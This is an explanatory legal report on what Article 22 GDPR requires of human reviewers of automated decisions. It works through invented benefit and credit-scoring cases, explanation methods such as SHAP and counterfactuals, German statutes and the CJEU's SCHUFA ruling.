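# Human review of Big Data decisions under Article 22 GDPR

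## What Article 22 asks of a human reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and must answer for that processing, such as a bank, an employer, a ride-hailing platform or a welfare office. Article 22 generally prohibits controllers from letting a machine take an important decision about a person. It allows three exceptions, and people whose cases fall under them can usually have a human review the decision.

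### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) gives everyone a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision about a person is solely automated if a machine reaches it without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions often, but not always, rest on profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the main official commentary, illustrate the difference with speeding fines. A fine based only on a camera's evidence is an automated decision without profiling, but it involves profiling if the amount depends on the driver's habits over time. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory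 body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued the guidelines and revised them in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced it.

Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or legal status, such as the cancellation of a contract, the denial of child benefit or a refusal of entry to a country. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The Article 29 Working Party looks for decisions that could seriously alter a person's circumstances or choices, affect them for a long time or, at the extreme, exclude them or discriminate against them. Its examples are credit, health services, jobs and university places. It decided that most targeted advertising does not meet this threshold, and Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, objected. The group pointed out that the guidance's sample audience, "women in the Brussels region", was much broader than the audiences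 Facebook then sold, because advertisers could combine behaviour, demographics and location to target a single person. It also wanted the working party to make clear that the person affected should not have to prove a significant effect. The revised guidelines have a narrower sample audience and a warning about tracking across websites, but the passage on effects still leaves open who must prove that an effect is significant.

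Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. They apply when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. Regulators read the contract exception narrowly and do not consider automation "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. In the working party's view, the exception may cover an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot find the suitable candidates without an automatic first sift.

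When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires the controller to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not mention decisions that a law authorises, where the law itself has to supply the safeguards. The working party seems to expect the same minimum there, but Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, writes only that such a law "might well" allow for a review, and that human rights and administrative law will often demand one when the state acts against a citizen. This gap in paragraph 3 is sizeable because government systems are the ones most likely to depend on an authorising law.

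The fourth paragraph prohibits basing a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, philosophical beliefs or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Even then, suitable safeguards must be in place.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, gives two typical cases for Article 22, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. It also adds to the article's safeguards, saying that people should receive specific information and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". ISW Legal's *Recital 71* notes that recitals guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves, so scholars argued for years over whether anyone could enforce a right to an explanation. Bygrave thought so, because contesting a decision is a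 form of review, and a fair review needs reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, has since found support for the idea in Article 15, which covers access to one's own data. In that case, from Vienna, a company had cited trade secrets to withhold part of the information. Rödl & Partner's *France*, a law-firm note on the ruling, reports that the court held that the explanation must be concise and accessible, and that a complex formula or a description of every computational step is not enough.

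One large question remained, and it turned on the word "right" in the first paragraph. If Article 22(1) is only something for people to invoke, a controller may automate freely until somebody objects. If it is a prohibition, the controller needs either an exception or a genuine human decision-maker in every case from the first day. The Article 29 Working Party argued for a prohibition. Explicit consent would be an odd exception to a right to object, it reasoned, since nobody can object and consent to the same processing. And because an objection is already a demand for a human, anyone could cancel the contract and consent exceptions simply by objecting. Bygrave found that the wording and the drafting history pointed the other way. The regulators' view won. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* tells the public that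 such processing is lawful only under the three exceptions, and the CJEU has confirmed the prohibition. (Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the Union, has replaced the article with new Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. In the Union it remains in force.)

The rule dates back to 1978, when France adopted the first version after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link all its files on citizens through a single identifier. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, found concerns in the parliamentary papers about American "crime coefficients" and a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The French act barred judges from basing any appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile, barred everyone else from relying on such a profile alone, and let people dispute both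 the data and the logic. Portugal and Spain followed in the early 1990s, and Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule to every member state. While drafting it, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The article had little effect in practice. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, likened it to a house of cards because it applied only if every one of a series of conditions held. He later reported that the few cases to reach court under either the old article or the new one tended to end with a finding that the system was not fully automated. One of them, in The Hague in 2020, concerned a digital questionnaire that assessed the psychological state of gun licence applicants. During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament tried to widen the rule to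 profiling decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text left out "predominantly". Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged the new article stronger on its face than the old one but doubted that it would change much.

### Before the decision and after it

Because "solely" stayed in the text, whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether a human took part and when. The Article 29 Working Party illustrates the limit with two cases in which someone applies for a loan online and a computer produces a profile of them. At one bank an employee looks at the profile and decides whether to lend, while at the other the algorithm decides and the answer goes straight to the applicant.

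The employee at the first bank provides human involvement, which means a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. If that part is real, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The second bank's decision is solely automated, so the bank needs one of the exceptions. A dissatisfied applicant can then ask for human intervention, which means a person reviews the decision after the machine has made it. In this report, "reviewer" means the person in either role.

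Human involvement and human intervention are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences. The working party itself mixed them up in October 2017, when its test for a genuine human role before the decision began "To qualify as human intervention". The revised text says "involvement". If a human is genuinely involved before the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under paragraph 3 to a second look. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the rights to see and correct one's data. A controller that stays within Article 22 and uses an exception must provide human intervention. The two also create different amounts of work, because involvement has to happen in every case, while intervention is needed only when somebody asks for it.

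This creates an awkward incentive, because a weak human check before the decision can leave an applicant worse off than no check at all. If a regulator or court accepts the check as real, the applicant loses the right to a proper review afterwards. The guidelines are therefore strict about what counts as human involvement. The controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". Oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. In the working party's example of a decision outside Article 22, the machine's output is in effect a recommendation, and the human takes account of other factors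 before deciding.

Bygrave had read the 1995 directive in much the same way. On his reading, a decision is solely automated unless someone actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes the decision, and signing the letter is not enough. He noted that the rule would never apply if human involvement in writing the program were enough to exclude a decision. But active assessment happens in the reviewer's head, and reviewers may sincerely believe they are exercising judgement while leaning on the score. This is known as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Bygrave reports that some scholars conclude from research on this bias that many decisions with a human nominally in charge belong under Article 22.

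The guidelines word the test for intervention after the decision slightly differently. The reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should make "a thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the person affected has added. The test for involvement doesn't mention such additions. A rejected borrower may know that the arrears on file belong to a namesake, or that an illness explains six bad months, and the reviewer has to weigh that against everything else. The Article 29 Working Party also suggests putting a link to the appeals process in the message that delivers the decision, agreeing a time limit and naming a contact.

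Article 22 now gives people an express right to contest a decision, but neither that right nor the review guarantees a particular outcome. Under the old directive, Bygrave wrote, a controller facing an objection had to critically re-examine the criteria behind the decision, but did not have to change or add to them.

The controller is responsible for most of the proof of human involvement. The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and the working party applies this to human involvement. The controller should identify the degree of involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. This allocation is sensible because a loan applicant cannot see whether the employee read the file or clicked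 through it. The guidelines call for a record of only the degree and stage, not the minutes spent on each case or the override rate (the share of automated outputs that reviewers change), though later regulators have drawn up more detailed criteria. A low override rate would not be enough to show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, since the automated outputs may be very accurate.

### Authority, capability, thorough assessment

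Read together, the two passages contain three conditions for a real review, whether it comes before the decision or after it.

Authority is the power to change the decision. A call-centre worker who can only pass on a complaint does not have it, and neither does a case officer whose software does not allow a departure from the score. Of the three, authority is the easiest for an outsider to check, because job descriptions, internal rules and software permissions provide evidence of it. Formal power can still mean little in practice if staff expect trouble for using it.

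Capability is the ability to judge the decision. The guidelines call it "competence" in one passage and "capability" in the other, and define neither. It has to include some grasp of how the machine reached its result. Bygrave derived as much from the 1995 directive: if people had a right to know the logic of a decision, then decision-makers had to be able to follow that logic themselves, with documents at hand showing which categories of data went in and what role each one played. Two decades later he was less sure that this was realistic. In Bygrave's later essay he questions whether EU legislators fully appreciated the position of a controller who must explain a machine-learning system and struggles to understand it. (Machine learning means that the program derives its own rules from example data.)

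An explanation that is good enough for the applicant may not be enough for the reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party asks controllers to tell people the main factors in a decision and their weight "on an aggregate level", meaning across applicants in general. That is enough for a person to judge whether a complaint is worth making. The reviewer has to decide whether the result is right for this applicant, and so needs to know how the factors worked together in this case. Most reviewers in a bank or a benefits office are presumably not experts in statistics, and Bygrave notes that techniques for explaining a system's output without exposing its source code tend to lack the right level of detail, at least for non-experts.

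A thorough assessment means examining all the relevant data. The October 2017 text was broader for involvement before the decision: the human was to consider "all the available input and output data". The revised wording, "all the relevant data", is easier to satisfy but leaves open how to decide what is relevant. A variable that moved the score is hard to call irrelevant, but the reviewer must understand the system to find out which variables did. Thoroughness therefore depends on capability, and a reviewer who lacks it may spend an hour on a file without examining the variables that decided the case.

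Even a good reviewer will miss some faults, because they do not show in a single file. A model that treats one district slightly worse than another, for example, looks reasonable case by case. The working party therefore also recommends checking the whole system by regularly testing the data for bias, auditing the algorithm, and using the findings to improve the design. Djeffal goes further, reading the phrase about suitable measures as a duty to design the system around people's rights, with no fixed list of remedies. In a system that flags possible tax fraud, for instance, explanations could help cheats evade detection, and independent oversight might protect taxpayers better. He is probably right that case-by-case review is not enough. But where Article 22(3) applies, human intervention is part of the legal minimum, and an audit cannot replace it.

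### When the data are too many to read

The three conditions are hardest to meet for Big Data decisions. A Big Data decision is one that a system computes statistically from many variables, using combined data from several sources that often collected it for some other purpose. Bygrave identifies two features of Big Data, its speed and its coverage of a whole population instead of a sample. Big Data analysis favours correlations over causes, and much of its appeal is that it finds correlations people ordinarily cannot see. A prediction made this way is an educated guess. It may be a very good one, but it is based on what tends to occur together, without an explanation of why.

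Such a decision also relies on data about other people. The guidelines describe profiling as a sequence in which a controller collects data, analyses them for correlations, and applies a correlation to an individual. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit based on the behaviour of other customers who live in the same area and shop at the same stores, without considering the customer's own repayment record. A reviewer could confirm every entry in that customer's file without learning anything about whether the cut was justified.

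Part of the difficulty comes from inferred data, the facts or probabilities about a person that a system derives and that nobody supplied or observed. The guidelines distinguish them from data that people provide, such as answers to a questionnaire, and from data that a controller observes, such as locations recorded by an app. A credit score is inferred, and someone else may then use it to make another decision. A reviewer can check a stated salary against a payslip, but no such document exists for a probability. The working party gives the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill, because it only expressed a likelihood. The patient may add a statement to the record, perhaps based on a more advanced model with more data, but that only adds a second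 estimate. The reviewer therefore can't check whether the inference is true, as one would with a date of birth. The reviewer can check whether the inputs were right, whether the model is sound, and whether the group's experience is a good enough guide to this particular person, though these questions are harder to answer.

The working party partly recognises the problem of scale. In discussing the contract exception, it accepts that routine human involvement can be impractical or impossible "due to the sheer quantity of data being processed". Yet it requires a thorough assessment of all the relevant data whenever someone asks for intervention, with no allowance for very large amounts of data.

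The two statements can be reconciled for some decisions. In the example of the popular employer, the quantity of data comes from the number of applicants. Although nobody can read tens of thousands of applications, few applicants complain and each file is short, so a person can thoroughly review an application on request.

A single file can also contain a large quantity of data, with hundreds of variables about one person, some of them inferred, from several sources. Waiting for a complaint does not help here, because the file is just as large at the review as it was at the decision. A reviewer who could not have worked through it beforehand cannot do so afterwards either, unless the controller provides more time or better tools, or the person's own account happens to point to the mistake. The guidelines do not distinguish between these two kinds of quantity. A controller can therefore cite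 the amount of data as a reason why it must automate, and then find that the same amount makes the review on which the exception depends unworkable. Controllers with no exception to rely on are not much better off. The working party says they may still use profiles if they significantly increase the level of human intervention, until the process is no longer fully automated. A reviewer must then work through the same large file in every case, whereas under an exception this would be needed only when somebody complained.

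## A benefit calculation and a 400-variable risk score compared

Article 22 does not distinguish between a program that calculates a percentage and a model that weighs hundreds of variables. The difference is obvious to the person who has to review the result, and two invented cases illustrate it.

### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical benefits scheme, the office pays 900 euros a month minus 30% of the claimant's income. One claimant earns 1,500 euros, so the office should deduct 450 and pay her 450. It pays her 390 instead, and she asks for a review. The reviewer works backwards from the payment. A payment of 390 means a deduction of 510, which is 30% of 1,700, but her payslip shows 1,500. Somebody typed the wrong income. The reviewer corrects it, and the claimant gets the missing 60 euros.

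This review meets the three conditions with little effort. The reviewer has the authority to change the amount, anyone who can calculate a percentage can judge it, and the relevant data consist of one figure supported by a document.

Brkan, in *Do Algorithms Rule the World*, gives a real example of the same kind. A camera measures a car's speed, the authority allows for measurement error, and a ticket follows automatically if the car was still above the limit. She sees no particular problem in explaining such a decision, because the rule can be stated in one sentence. A driver can dispute the limit on that road, the number plate or the camera's accuracy, and a reviewer can settle each dispute with a document or a photograph.

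Even a formula can leave room for dispute. The payslip may indeed show 1,700, but 200 of that may be a refund of travel expenses. The arithmetic is then correct, and the question is whether a refund counts as income. Brkan points out that automation presupposes rules that need little or no interpretation, and this rule needs some. Still, the reviewer knows exactly what the disagreement is about and which regulation to consult.

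In the other invented case, a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, and refuses everyone above 12%. The model uses 400 variables from 12 sources, including the application form, the bank's own records, a credit agency, a phone company and a data broker (a firm that compiles and sells information about people). One applicant scores 18%, and the bank's website rejects his application within seconds. He asks for a review.

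The reviewer could start by checking the inputs, as her colleague at the benefits office did. If each variable has a 0.995 probability of being right, independently of the others, then all 400 are right in about 13% of files (0.995 to the power of 400), and the average file contains two errors. At two minutes per variable, checking them all takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours for one applicant. This check does not cover how the variables work together. Four hundred variables form 79,800 pairs, any of which might interact, and checking them at one minute per pair would take about eight months of full-time work.

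Errors often occur together. If the phone company confuses the applicant with a namesake, all of its entries go wrong at once. In the extreme case, each of the 12 sources is either entirely right or entirely wrong, again with a 0.995 probability of being right. Each variable is as reliable as before, but now about 94% of files contain no errors (0.995 to the power of 12). The reviewer can also check such a file quickly, by confirming 12 identities instead of 400 entries. A bank that knows how errors arise in its data can therefore save its reviewers a lot of time, but more time would not remove every difficulty.

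### Where the review gets stuck

The payslip came from the claimant's employer, and the claimant has a copy. The bank's data came from a dozen organisations, some of which collected them for purposes unrelated to loans. The Article 29 Working Party describes an app that finds nearby restaurants with discounts, and its location data also reveal that the user gets home late. If "usually home after 11 p.m." is one of the 400 variables, the reviewer can confirm that the bank copied it correctly. To find out whether it is true, she would have to ask the supplier, who may have bought it from somebody else. She would also need to know why the applicant gets home late, since working nights and going to bars produce the same entry. The applicant could help, because he has a right to see the data used in his profile and can quickly recognise a wrong address.

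Inferred data is harder to check. The working party cites a study that combined Facebook "likes" with limited survey information and correctly predicted whether a user was Christian or Muslim 82% of the time. At that rate, a company with such a label for 1,000 people would have about 180 of them wrong, and a reviewer couldn't tell which from the files. The reviewer could ask the applicant, but religion is sensitive data and a lender has no good reason to ask about it. Inferences can also depend on other inferences. The working party mentions data brokers that sort consumers into groups with names like "Rural and Barely Making It". If the bank buys such a label, its model depends on the output of another company's model, whose inputs the bank may never see. On the working party's reading, the right to correct personal data extends to scores and categories, but correcting one requires some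 idea of the right value.

A reviewer checking the credit limit cut in the guidelines' example would also need the repayment histories of the customer's neighbours who shop at the same stores, and data protection law covers those neighbours too. Summary statistics could show her that people who shop at those stores default more often, but not whether this customer resembles them in any way that matters. Banning the use of such data would not obviously help customers, however, because the working party notes that lenders might use similar criteria to extend credit to people who have no conventional credit history and would otherwise get none.

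Interactions between variables can make a score hard to review even when every entry is true. With everything else in his file unchanged, the applicant might score 8% if he had neither moved house nor changed his phone number in the past six months, 10% if he had done one of these, and 18% if he had done both. The combination may be common among people avoiding their creditors, but it is also what one would expect of somebody who has just left a violent partner. A reviewer who checks the two entries separately will find that both are correct and neither looks serious. Fisher (2019), in *The GDPR v Machine Learning Algorithms*, blames the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even if all 400 variables were yes-or-no answers, the number of possible files would have 121 digits, so there are almost certainly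 no identical applicants whose outcomes the reviewer could look up.

She has no written rule to compare the result with either. The benefits formula comes from a regulation, so a program that deducts 35% is wrong. The bank's model derived its weights from past loans, and no text makes it a mistake to give a lot of weight to a new phone number. The Swedish data protection authority has asked for something close to a written rule. In March 2022 it fined Klarna, a Swedish bank, over a privacy notice that listed the types of data behind its credit decisions but not the circumstances that always lead to a refusal (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). The benefits office could meet this standard in one line by stating that anyone who earns 3,000 euros or more gets nothing. The lender in the invented case could perhaps name a few automatic grounds for refusal, such as bankruptcy, but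 these would not explain an applicant's 18%.

Finally, the score is a probability. A miscalculated benefit of 390 euros is wrong as soon as the office prints it, but one person's outcome can't prove a score of 18% wrong, just as it couldn't disprove the heart-disease profile in the guidelines. Only the outcomes of a group could show that the model was badly off, for example if 350 out of 1,000 borrowers with this score defaulted instead of about 180, and the reviewer has only one file. The bank lacks even that evidence for refused applicants, because they never received the loan.

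This last difficulty affects every prediction, including those that people make without a computer. Fisher describes a score that doctors use to estimate the risk of a stroke before prescribing blood thinners. It has eight questions, and two of the answers, being over 75 and having had a stroke before, count double. Because the rule is short and written down, any doctor can check the total by hand, but the result is still only a probability.

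### Three meanings of "reassess"

According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's commentary, a person who contests a decision can demand a serious, and not merely formal, re-assessment by a human being. In practice, "re-assessment" can mean running the model again, checking its inputs and reasons, or making a new decision based on independent evidence.

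The bank can rerun the model in a second if it has kept the file and the model version. A rerun would catch a mix-up between two applicants or a transmission fault. It would not have helped the benefits claimant, because the same 1,700 produces the same 390. Brkan separates reasons from what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that everyone faces the same rules, that the controller fixed them before seeing the data, and that the outcome is reproducible. A rerun can only help to show regularity. It doesn't satisfy Article 22 by itself, because no person has assessed anything, and a reviewer who sees the second 18% and signs is rubber-stamping.

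The benefits reviewer checked both the inputs and the reasons, which clearly satisfies Article 22. The loan reviewer can check many of the inputs in a day or two, but she can check the reasons only as far as the bank's software can explain them. Nobody has settled how incomplete such a check may be. Helbing does not count sorting out obviously implausible cases before a decision as human involvement, and a quick look for glaring errors afterwards should not count either. A check probably passes if the reviewer verifies the entries that most affected the score, understands how they combined in this case and is free to depart from the result. Confirming the inputs alone is not enough, because the model may still treat correct inputs incorrectly.

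To decide afresh, the reviewer ignores the 18% score, asks for payslips, bank statements and a list of debts, talks to the applicant, and judges the loan as a bank clerk would have done before scoring existed. For the benefits claimant, this is much the same as checking the input, but for the bank's applicant it is a different decision based on different evidence. Deciding afresh is also the most promising of the three under Article 22, provided that the bank lets her lend to somebody with a score of 18%. She can understand the evidence and consider the applicant's own account. In Helbing's view, a person has to consider that account, and a menu of ready-made statements is not enough.

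The bank might object that the clerk has ignored most of the data, although the guidelines call for an assessment of all the relevant data. But if all 400 variables are relevant, the bank needs a reviewer who can assess them, and if a sound decision is possible without most of them, the bank will struggle to explain why it collected them. The working party expects controllers to be able to justify the data they hold. A more practical objection is that applicants who complain would face a different standard from those who don't, and that the clerk may predict defaults less well than the model.

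A reviewer can't always decide afresh. A loan officer can check payslips, but when a system flags someone only because of an unusual pattern in the data, there may be no independent evidence of what it predicts. The GDPR also doesn't specify who should review an objection. Brkan asks whether it should be the official who handles the file, a colleague or an independent body. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest a decision is more than the right to human intervention, and that developers should build systems from the outset so that people can contest the results. For the bank, this would mean planning the review before choosing the 400 variables.

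### Explanations after the fact

The reviewer can't work out alone how the model reached its output, so she needs software to explain it. Brkan writes that a good explanation would contain the input data, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance, and an account in words of why the decision was reached. Brkan expected people to get only the account in words in practice. She thought decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, could still be explained. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many small units, were in her view almost impossible to explain unless another algorithm measured the influence of each input.

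Feature-attribution methods are algorithms of this kind. They give each variable a number for its share in the score. Mike names two of them, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which remain standard examples a decade later. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model for files similar to the applicant's, and its weights serve as the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the variables one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes over all possible orders. With 400 variables there are too many orders to try, so the software generally relies on estimates or shortcuts.

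This gives the reviewer a shortlist. She can check the 20 variables with the largest shares in 40 minutes, instead of spending 13 hours on all 400. On the earlier assumptions, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of these 20 is wrong, compared with 87% for the whole file. Most of the errors she misses will be harmless, but some may matter a lot and stay off the list because the error itself made the variable's share small. If a supplier has lost the record of the applicant's nine years with the same employer, for example, a variable that should have lowered his score may contribute almost nothing, so she has no reason to check it.

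The numbers can also mislead her after she has found an error in the data. In the example with the move and the new phone number, SHAP's rule gives each of them 5 percentage points, because whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds 8, for an average of 5. Suppose she discovers that the applicant never changed his number. If she subtracts 5 from 18, she gets 13%, which is still above the bank's limit of 12%, and she upholds the refusal. But the model's actual score without the new number is 10%, so the bank should have lent him the money. She can avoid this by correcting the entry and running the model again, but only if she knows that subtracting a factor's share doesn't necessarily give the score without that factor.

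A counterfactual explanation would have helped her more. It describes a change to the file, ideally the smallest one, that would have reversed the decision. In this case, it would state that with the old phone number, the applicant would have scored 10% and got the loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works. The CJEU has since suggested, in the Vienna case on trade secrets, that telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result could be a sufficient explanation. A counterfactual also shows the reviewer an entry that the decision depended on, so she can check it first.

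However, one file usually has many counterfactuals. The applicant would also have got the loan if he had not moved, and perhaps if he had been five years older or had asked for 2,000 euros less. Whoever writes the software decides which to show, so the reviewer may check the phone number thoroughly without learning about the others.

Both methods describe only what the model does with a file. She has to judge for herself whether an entry is true, and whether it is reasonable to hold a new phone number against someone who changed it for safety. Mike concluded in 2026 that explanation methods are legally necessary but insufficient without genuine human oversight and other safeguards. He also cites a warning by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that partial explanations can leave out critical logic. If a bank buys its scores, the supplier may want to keep the model secret even from the bank's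 own staff. The working party still expects a controller that relies on a score to be able to explain it, wherever it came from.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions. As Mike summarises her 2018 paper, explaining an opaque model afterwards is fundamentally inadequate, and controllers should use interpretable models from the start. Rudin argues persuasively that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reviewer can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from Florida, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American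 courts use and whose formula is secret.

Suppose the bank replaced its model with a scorecard of ten questions. On the earlier assumptions, 95% of files would contain no errors, a full check would take 20 minutes, and there would be only 45 pairs of questions to consider. The reviewer could see that a new phone number lowers the applicant's score by three points, ask him about it and decide whether the deduction makes sense in his case. The score would still be a probability based on other people's behaviour, but she would have a written rule, which would make her task much more like the benefits office's.

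The scorecard's shortness matters as well as its readability. Checking the inputs to a formula that adds up 400 weighted variables would take the same 13 hours, even if the formula were fully disclosed and had no interactions between variables.

The usual objection to a simpler model is that it would be less accurate. Fisher, a doctor, wrote in 2019 that algorithms with a few variables are easier to explain but do not perform very well, and he expected a trade-off between performance and explicability. Lower accuracy would be serious in medicine, where better predictions can save lives. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables, the form in which lenders and benefits offices usually hold their data. Fisher offers no measurements, and Rudin's three rules come from a single field, so neither shows whether a simpler model would be less accurate for loans.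 The bank could find out by building both models and comparing them on the same past loans.

If the readable model were less accurate, applicants would suffer too. Among 100,000 applications, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions, most of which nobody would contest. Helbing also argues that the GDPR's fairness principle requires a model's conclusions to be more likely to be correct when the possible harm is greater. But if ten variables did almost as well as 400, the principle of data minimisation would count against the larger model, because the bank could hardly show that it needed the other 390. I would put the burden of proof on the controller, since only the controller can run the comparison.

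### Simple programs and German law

Decisions made by simple if-then programs can fall under Article 22. Helbing gives cash machines and billing programs as examples, because the test is whether a human makes the decision, however simple the software is. He adds that the decision must involve at least some evaluation of the person, so a door that only compares fingerprints is outside the article. The invented benefits letter is probably covered, since it turns a person's economic situation into a legal entitlement. This is so even though a clerk typed 1,700, because Helbing does not count preparatory work by people who have no say in the decision.

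The benefits office therefore needs an exception, most likely a law that authorises the automation and supplies safeguards. Germany has several such laws. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision fully automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, which is room for its own judgement in applying a legal term. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace the section to a 2017 reform and find few uses so far, chiefly vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. The provision for those notices, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also applies only where there is no discretion or margin of appreciation.

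Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches. A program may be unable to apply a term such as "prevailing public interest", even if the law allows only one correct application. Some scholars would exclude such terms from automation, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that in the section's legislative history. Helbing thinks a person must apply these terms, as well as hardship clauses in student aid.

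The reform also requires an authority that automates its decisions to take account of relevant facts that a party reports and that the automatic procedure would miss. A claimant could rely on this to have her refunded travel expenses considered. Parallel provisions for social benefits and taxes allow full automation unless something in the individual case requires an official. Taxpayers can ask for an official in a special field of the tax return, while the general and social codes don't specify how to ask. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the restrictions of section 35a, but requires regular checks of the algorithms and obliges authorities to offer advice and hearings in person or by other non-digital means.

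Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer automate a decision on a claim in two situations (English text from activeMind.legal, *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Either the insurer grants the request, or it applies binding rules on fees for medical treatment and offers at least human intervention if it doesn't pay in full. Brkan explains that the first provision is meant to cover people who claim against somebody else's insurer and so have no contract with it. Helbing reports that a failed reform would have deleted this provision as superfluous, because Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that give people everything they asked for. Section 37 still stands, and according to a version note by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, the amendments of January 2025 concerned other parts of the act. The Administrative Procedure Act is less settled,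 because the federal government planned to put a further bill to amend it before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

Both German provisions mostly confine full automation to decisions that a reviewer can check against a written rule, like the 450 euros. This limit doesn't depend on the number of variables, however, and the provisions barely address systems that only advise. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German law doesn't strongly restrict decision support, despite the risk of automation bias. An authority with discretion can't let a 400-variable score refuse an application by itself, but it can show the score to the official who decides.

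## SCHUFA: credit scores that banks follow

In consumer lending, one company often computes the score and another decides on the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, doesn't lend money but tells banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords how likely someone is to pay. Hartmann's *Schufa* (2026) reports that it receives about 340,000 enquiries a day and holds files on some 68 million people. Tagesschau's *SCHUFA-Score darf nicht maßgeblich für Bonität sein* describes its old basic score as the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person would meet their financial obligations. SCHUFA calculated this by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they would behave as the group had. When a bank rejects somebody because of such a score, it matters which company made the decision, because that company needs an exception under Article 22 and must provide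 the human reviewer.

### The OQ case

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

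OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether computing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

If the score is only preparation, as SCHUFA argued, and the bank's refusal is the only decision, the applicant may never get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. Conference slides by Blasek (2025) show this as a loop in which the applicant asks the bank, then the agency, and learns nothing useful from either. SCHUFA's argument has some merit, since a bank is free to ignore a score and an unused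 score does no harm, but the CJEU saw a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The court considered the article's three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It dealt with the second condition, that the decision be solely automated, in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question. For the third, a legal or similarly significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it computes a score on which a third party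 "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

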